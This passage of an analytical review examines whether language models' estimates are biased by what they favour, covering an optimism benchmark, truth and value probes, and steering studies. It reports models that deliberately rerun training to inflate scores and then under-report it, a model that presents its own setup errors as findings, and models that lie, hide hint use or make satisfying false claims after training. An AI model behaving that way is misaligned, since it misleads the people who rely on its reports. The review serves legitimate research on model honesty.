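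In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the arguments on each side. People's support for a policy correlated strongly with how strong they found the arguments for it relative to those against (0.79 and 0.90 across conditions). The models' correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, each lower than the human figure in the same experiment. A model's answers to related questions may therefore not all come from one underlying view. If so, a shift in one answer, such as a severity rating, is weak evidence that its other judgements have shifted too.

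### A score that cannot detect optimism

Models could also be too hopeful without having a goal. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 short invented scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothes shop starting to sell online. For each scenario, they asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. If $s$ and $f$ are the two answers in per cent, the score is

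$$s - (100 - f) = s + f - 100.$$

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average score is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. But swapping the model's probabilities for success and failure gives the same score. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. They describe the resulting score of −8 as pessimistic, although both answers are fairly hopeful.

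To see what the score measures, let $p$ be the true chance of success. Let $o$ be the amount by which the model is too hopeful, and $c$ the amount by which it overstates the chance of whatever the question asks about. Then

$$s = p + o + c, \qquad f = (100 - p) - o + c, \qquad s + f - 100 = 2c.$$

The optimism $o$ cancels out, so the score measures only $c$. A model that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, even if every venture failed.

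Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, so they tended to overstate whichever outcome the question mentioned. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had negative scores because their two answers usually added up to less than 100. This is inconsistent, but it isn't evidence of optimism or pessimism.

Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers to the two questions separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the tendency to overstate both but keeps the optimism, so half of $s - f + 100$ equals $p + o$, the chance of success that the two answers imply.

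| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Score | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

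GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic under the official score, even though they rated failure as more likely than success. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, the positive score comes entirely from high estimates of failure. Gemini Pro 3.1 has the lowest implied chance of success of the six models, slightly below that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model with a "pessimistic" score.

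Even these separate figures can't show whether a model is too hopeful, because the students and shops are invented and nobody knows how often they succeed. Cho and Koshiyama compare the figures with 50%, and describe Sonnet's estimates of failure as nearly accurate because they average 48.9%. But all six models would be too pessimistic if the true success rate were 60%, and too optimistic if it were 40%. The models can still be compared with each other, since they all judged the same scenarios. Gemini Flash 3, for example, was about five points more hopeful than Gemini Pro 3.1.

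Cho and Koshiyama have better evidence on how training affects such answers, from comparing models before and after tuning. The score fell in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose in all four pairs of Llama models. Tuning therefore seems to change how much a model overstates the outcomes it is asked about, in a direction that depends on the developer's methods. The score doesn't measure whether tuning also makes the model more hopeful.

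None of these scenarios gave the models anything to gain from success, so even if the models really were too optimistic, that wouldn't be evidence of desirability bias. When the scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it correctly.

### Overstated research and a preference for one's own work

Models might also be said to have a stake in some tasks, because they are supposed to succeed at them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

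Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. In their transcripts, both recognized that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were, even where the model's own reasoning showed that it had built on existing work.

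If a model knows that its scores are inflated and reports them anyway, its own estimate is more accurate than its report, as with the founder's inflated forecast to her investors. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was cheating, confusion or incoherence. A model that recognized the problem while planning the runs but lost track of it before writing up the results would leave much the same record as one that knowingly reported inflated scores. Training could also have taught the models to write confident reports whatever they had found.

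Another case is harder to read as dishonest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This may have been wishful thinking, since an interesting finding is more welcome than a faulty setup, but carelessness alone could also explain the mistake.

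Models also tend to prefer their own output when they judge text, according to research that Brown and colleagues cite. A model might overrate its work because it wants to have done well. The cause might also be blind spots, since a model that failed to notice a flaw while writing will probably miss it when grading. Or the model may like a familiar style, whoever wrote the text. Researchers could help separate these explanations by showing a model its own work and someone else's with the names swapped. If the model preferred whichever text carried its name, it would be favouring the work because it believed the work was its own. If it still preferred the text it had actually written, blind spots or a taste for the style would be the better explanation.

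## How language models represent value and truth internally

The experiments in the previous section measured what models report. Researchers can also look for a model's estimate in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. They have found internal signals for approval, truth and expected success, and some of these overlap in ways that might let a preference affect a judgement.

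### Probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To train a probe for truth, researchers give the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", record the activations $h$ at the last token and label each statement true or false. The simplest probe finds weights $w$ that make

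$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

fit the labels as well as possible, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. The product $w \cdot h$, called the projection, measures how far a statement lies along that direction.

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers also test directions by steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs and check whether its answers change.

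A probe can fit its training examples perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards. These probes had learned something closer to whether the city and country match. Probes in the middle layers ranked both kinds of statement well.

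*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a related problem. A model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. Probes are often scored by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a fully reversed one gives 0. On a reward-trained Gemma model that lied to every rival, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. A researcher with only the ally-trained probe might have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

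### One direction for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) claim that a single internal representation underlies a model's judgments of both value and truth. They recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-14B as it supported or opposed 134 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which those activations varied most. In a middle layer, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and the activations' projections onto it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices. Shifting the activations along this direction also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be.

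The model then judged simple statements about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", answering "right" or "wrong". Lu and colleagues derived a separate "truth" direction from the model's activations during this task. The statements' projections onto the two directions had a correlation of 0.995. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model represents what is good and what is true along a shared dimension, which they named the valence-assent axis.

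The two directions are less alike than the 0.995 correlation between their projections suggests. If houses stand along a road that runs from west to east, how far north-east each one lies is perfectly correlated with how far south-east it lies, although the two directions are at right angles. Similarly, if the activations in the alphabet task mostly form one cluster for "right" and another for "wrong", any direction that separates the clusters will give much the same projections. The correlation between the directions themselves was 0.640, and it ranged from 0.382 to 0.804 in the seven other models. These values are still far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the directions do overlap.

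Steering along the axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards the wrong answer about whether "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, the model stressed their differences and answered "no" when steered one way, but stressed how they are classified and answered "yes" when steered the other way. Across 30 factual questions, going from no steering to full steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a false but coherent argument, relative to a sound one, by about 19.

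This resembles the case-building that Kunda describes in people, except that here the experimenters supplied the conclusion. The experiment shows that a conclusion can shape the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it, but not that a model's goals produce such conclusions.

### Truth or agreement

In every task that Lu and colleagues used to find these directions, the model had to give a verdict by supporting or opposing an opinion, calling a word positive or negative, or calling a statement right or wrong. The axis might therefore track whether the model is about to agree rather than what is true. We can distinguish these possibilities only when the model makes mistakes. For four of the eight models, the table shows how well positions on the axis predicted each model's answers and the true answers in the alphabet task.

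| Model | Correct answers | AUC for the model's answer | AUC for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

The 0.995 correlation comes from the 14B model, which was right so often that its answers and the truth are hard to tell apart, as in Jayabahu's conversations with allies. Gemma did little better than guessing, and the axis predicted its answers perfectly but the truth much less well. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than it predicted the truth, so agreement explains most of the results. The exception is the largest model, in which the axis tracked the truth almost perfectly even where the model answered wrongly.

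It seems unlikely that the axis only promotes the word "yes" or something like it, because the answers also included arbitrary letters and ratings from 0 to 9. A preference for a word can also be separate from a tendency to agree. According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models asked questions in English leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

But "agreement" may also be too narrow a description. Steering made the model prefer "correct" to "incorrect" in a prompt that contained no claim to agree with, and it had no significant effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana". A general signal for a favourable verdict would fit both findings. It would also explain why "good" and "true" overlap, since both call for a favourable answer in these tasks. Lu and colleagues similarly describe the axis as a signal for assent, and they expect it to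 have little influence on a simple calculation such as 3 + 8.

Asking a model whether a statement is wrong, instead of whether it is right, would help to separate truth from agreement, because a model that recognizes a false statement would then have to agree that it is wrong. Another check is to test negated statements. The truth direction in *Social Priors* (2026) passed this check, ranking every true statement above every false one among both plain and negated statements. A model can therefore have a signal for truth that doesn't depend on how a sentence is phrased, even if the valence-assent axis is not that signal.

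### When moral goodness affects other ratings

The order of the alphabet is neither good nor bad news, so those tests can't show whether liking something makes it seem truer. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) came closer to testing this by varying moral goodness separately from two more factual qualities, grammatical correctness and price. One set of 68 sentences described good and bad deeds with different numbers of grammatical errors. Another set mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background of each deed, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist.

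People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a flawless sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, and gave one about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29. Its ratings of economic value correlated more strongly with its moral ratings (0.73) than with actual prices (0.24).

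The influence was mainly in one direction, since bad grammar and cheap objects hardly affected moral ratings. It also varied between models. The closed models showed no significant link between morality and grammar, but some, including GPT-5.4 nano, showed one between morality and economic value.

Cho and colleagues then found the direction that separates good deeds from bad ones and reversed each activation's position along it. Removing the direction had not worked reliably in their validation tests. After the reversal, ratings of grammar and economic value became more accurate, which suggests that the moral signal had been interfering with them. The economic ratings are harder to interpret than the grammar ratings because the model was instructed to rate the whole sentence. It could be reasonable to rate saving a stranger's life as more economically valuable than selling counterfeit medicine,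 whatever watch the sentence mentions.

Of these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that approval can distort an answer to a more factual question. But the distortion is a halo effect, in which one good quality makes others look better. It isn't desirability bias, because the model had nothing to gain from a sentence being grammatical or a watch being expensive.

### A direction that tracks expected success

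A model working on a task has something like a stake in the result. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model expects to succeed. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only a score of +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point, the player works out the rule. The researchers took the first paragraph after that and subtracted the average activations before the required feature (here, the dash) from the average activations after it. The difference, called the value axis, should capture the change from not yet having met the rule to having met it.

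The axis also predicted and influenced the model's behaviour outside the game. After the model attempted a competition mathematics problem, its activations along the axis predicted whether it would call its own answer correct, with an AUC above 0.75. These activations fell when the model interrupted itself with words such as "Wait". Steering towards high value made the model less likely to change course and more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed. On programming problems, the same steering led it to write shorter code with fewer comments.

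Jiang and colleagues included the control that the valence-assent study lacks. When they asked whether an answer was incorrect instead of correct, the pattern reversed. Readings on the axis were higher for "no" than for "yes", and steering towards high value made "yes" less common. The axis therefore doesn't just promote agreement.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of a model, each to prefer one particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. The training compared pairs of answers, with no mention of value or confidence. On average, the copies picked their preferred word 27% of the time before training and 88% after. The share of trials in which that word scored highest on the value axis rose from 21%, about chance, to 36.2%. This share rose in 44 of the 50 copies. Training ten other copies to avoid a word had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

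The preference also affected unrelated work. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the copies to solve programming problems and use a given word in the names of functions and variables. When the word was the one the copy preferred, its code had fewer comments and fewer lines, as it did when the researchers steered towards high value. Other words had no such effect, so the request to include a word was not itself the cause. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it.

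These effects depended on the model itself using the word. In ten of the copies, the share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's prompt. Steering up the value of an option in the prompt also didn't make the model choose it more often. A second direction, which Jiang and colleagues built by comparing paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback, did respond to preferred words in the prompt. They suggest this second direction reflects how good something is, while the value axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing.

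This is close to a preference biasing an estimate. When a copy trained to say "accordion" says it in a word-choice task, greater confidence is justified because its training rewarded that answer. But a variable called "accordion" doesn't justify greater confidence in a program, since the name doesn't affect whether the program works. If the value axis measures expected success, a learned preference has raised that expectation for the program for no good reason.

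The evidence that this happened in the programming task is indirect, because short code and sparse comments are only signs of confidence. During training, a correct answer consisted only of the preferred word, so the word might instead have become a cue to answer briefly. Asking the copies how likely each program was to pass its tests, and then running the tests, would help to distinguish these explanations. The affected estimate is also about the model's own performance. A founder with the same bias would feel more confident in her business plan after using a favourite phrase in it, which is different from expecting customers because she wants them.

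### Predicting when a hint will change an answer

Researchers can also read activations before a model has written any reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking one option as correct. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its original answer despite the hint, and aligned if it had chosen the hinted option without the hint.

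The analysis covered only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning predicted motivated cases about as well as GPT-5 nano did when given the whole trace, and a probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. Other probes identified which option the hint had favoured. Their accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, barely above chance in the middle and high again near the end, as though the model returned to the hint before answering.

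A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has given an incomplete account of its reasoning, but that doesn't mean it wanted the hinted answer to be true. Suppose a model gives option A a 40% chance, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, then learns that an expert picked B. If the expert is right 80% of the time and errs evenly across the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the chance of B to 84%, so a model with no preference should switch to B. In this experiment the hints carried no information, because each option of each question was hinted in turn, but a model that saw one prompt at a time couldn't know that. The models also followed hints least often on algebra problems, where they could work out the answer, and more often on common-sense questions, as a sensible reasoner would.

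The probe may therefore detect both the model's uncertainty about the question and the presence of a hint. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to separate a model's response to evidence from sycophancy. It treats a user's stated belief as evidence and compares its effect with that of the same belief attributed to a third party. If the model shifts further toward the belief when it is the user's, the difference may reflect sycophancy, unless the model has reason to treat the user as better informed than the third party.

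The method would be more informative if researchers replaced the hint with a goal. They could use the profit objective from the previous section and test whether the model is already leaning towards dismissing a danger before it starts to reason.

### Whether training on approval changed beliefs or reports

Training on human ratings can reward a hopeful answer before anyone finds out whether it is true, which is one condition under which training might distort an estimate. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of such training in a simulated shop, where an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant has information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature,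 before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of each possible answer. They compared these probabilities $p$ with the model's explicit claims $y$, where 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", using what they call the Bullshit Index:

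$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is near 0 if claims closely follow beliefs or consistently contradict them, and near 1 if claims are unrelated to beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285.

The trained model also made many more claims that its own multiple-choice answers suggested were probably false. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

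That reading is fair, but the estimates could still have shifted somewhat. If training had made the model 20 percentage points more confident that every product had the feature, without changing its claims, the index would have stayed the same, because adding a constant to one quantity doesn't change a correlation. Grouping the cases by belief has a similar limit. It shows what the model claims at each level of belief, but not how many cases have moved to a higher level. The direct test is to compare the model's average belief about the same products before and after training.

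The multiple-choice answer is also a report, although it isn't meant to please a customer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about a different experiment, arguing that a later question may show only what the model favours at that moment, not a belief it held earlier. There may also be no single belief to find, particularly in a small model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether one hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how a model would respond to new prompts. It predicted responses well for highly capable models and generally less well for less capable ones.

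Training can also change how a model represents truth internally. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied truth probes to models before and after several kinds of training, using a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin raised the score of false claims those figures would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended such claims 14% of the time. Training it on bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave well beyond medical questions, raised the score of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. That model defended false statements 56% of the time and relied on them in later reasoning 82% of the time.

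A model can therefore say false things fluently while its internal score for them barely changes, but some training shifts the score, the answers and the later reasoning together. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may measure how plausible or coherent a statement seems rather than whether the model believes it. They also didn't give the model a reason to want the false statements to be true, so the shift of 0.28 isn't evidence of wishful thinking.

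### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures a model's estimate of an external fact from its activations while switching which answer would benefit the model. No published study appears to have done this as of early December 2026.

Jayabahu's game comes close, because it rewards the model for telling the truth to one listener and lying to the other, and a probe can read the true bit in both cases. But the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, none of the trained or instructed models lied reliably. The model also gains nothing from the bit being 1 rather than 0, since the reward depends on what it says, so it has no reason for wishful thinking.

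In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and values in the same agent, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a text maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to read where the agent thought it was, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best move given its apparent belief. Reasoning cut this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes read its position less precisely. The goal stayed in one place throughout, and the agent could see the whole maze. With part of the maze hidden, researchers could move the goal and check whether the agent's believed position drifted towards it.

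The missing experiment would apply the payoff reversal described earlier to versions of a model that must infer a fact from ambiguous evidence, such as whether maintenance records point to a fault in a machine. Researchers would read each version's estimate from its internal activations before it answers, and use steering to check that the estimate guides its decisions. They would also have to ask some questions in reverse, because otherwise they could mistake a direction that tracks good news or agreement for one that tracks the fault.

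If researchers train a new probe for each version, differences between the probes could look like differences in the model's beliefs. With one of Jayabahu's prompts, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.080 in conversations with rivals, while one carried over unchanged from another prompt had 0.986. But a single probe trained on the true answers under both stakes would learn to ignore whatever the stake changes, and could miss a biased estimate that guides the model's decisions. It would be better to train the probe with nothing at stake, on questions where the true answer often differs from the one the model is supposed to give, and keep it fixed when introducing the stakes.

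The model also needs a real stake in the outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that offering models outcomes they consistently chose in comparisons did not reliably change the quality of their work. Urging them to try harder, giving them a role to play, and offering harmful outcomes did. A promised benefit might therefore have no effect, and a role might change the answers for reasons unrelated to the stake, as business language may have done in the profit experiment. Training separate copies on opposite rewards would give them a stronger stake, provided the researchers first showed that each copy would act to bring about its preferred outcome. Without that check, an unchanged estimate could simply mean that the model had no preference about whether the machine was faulty.
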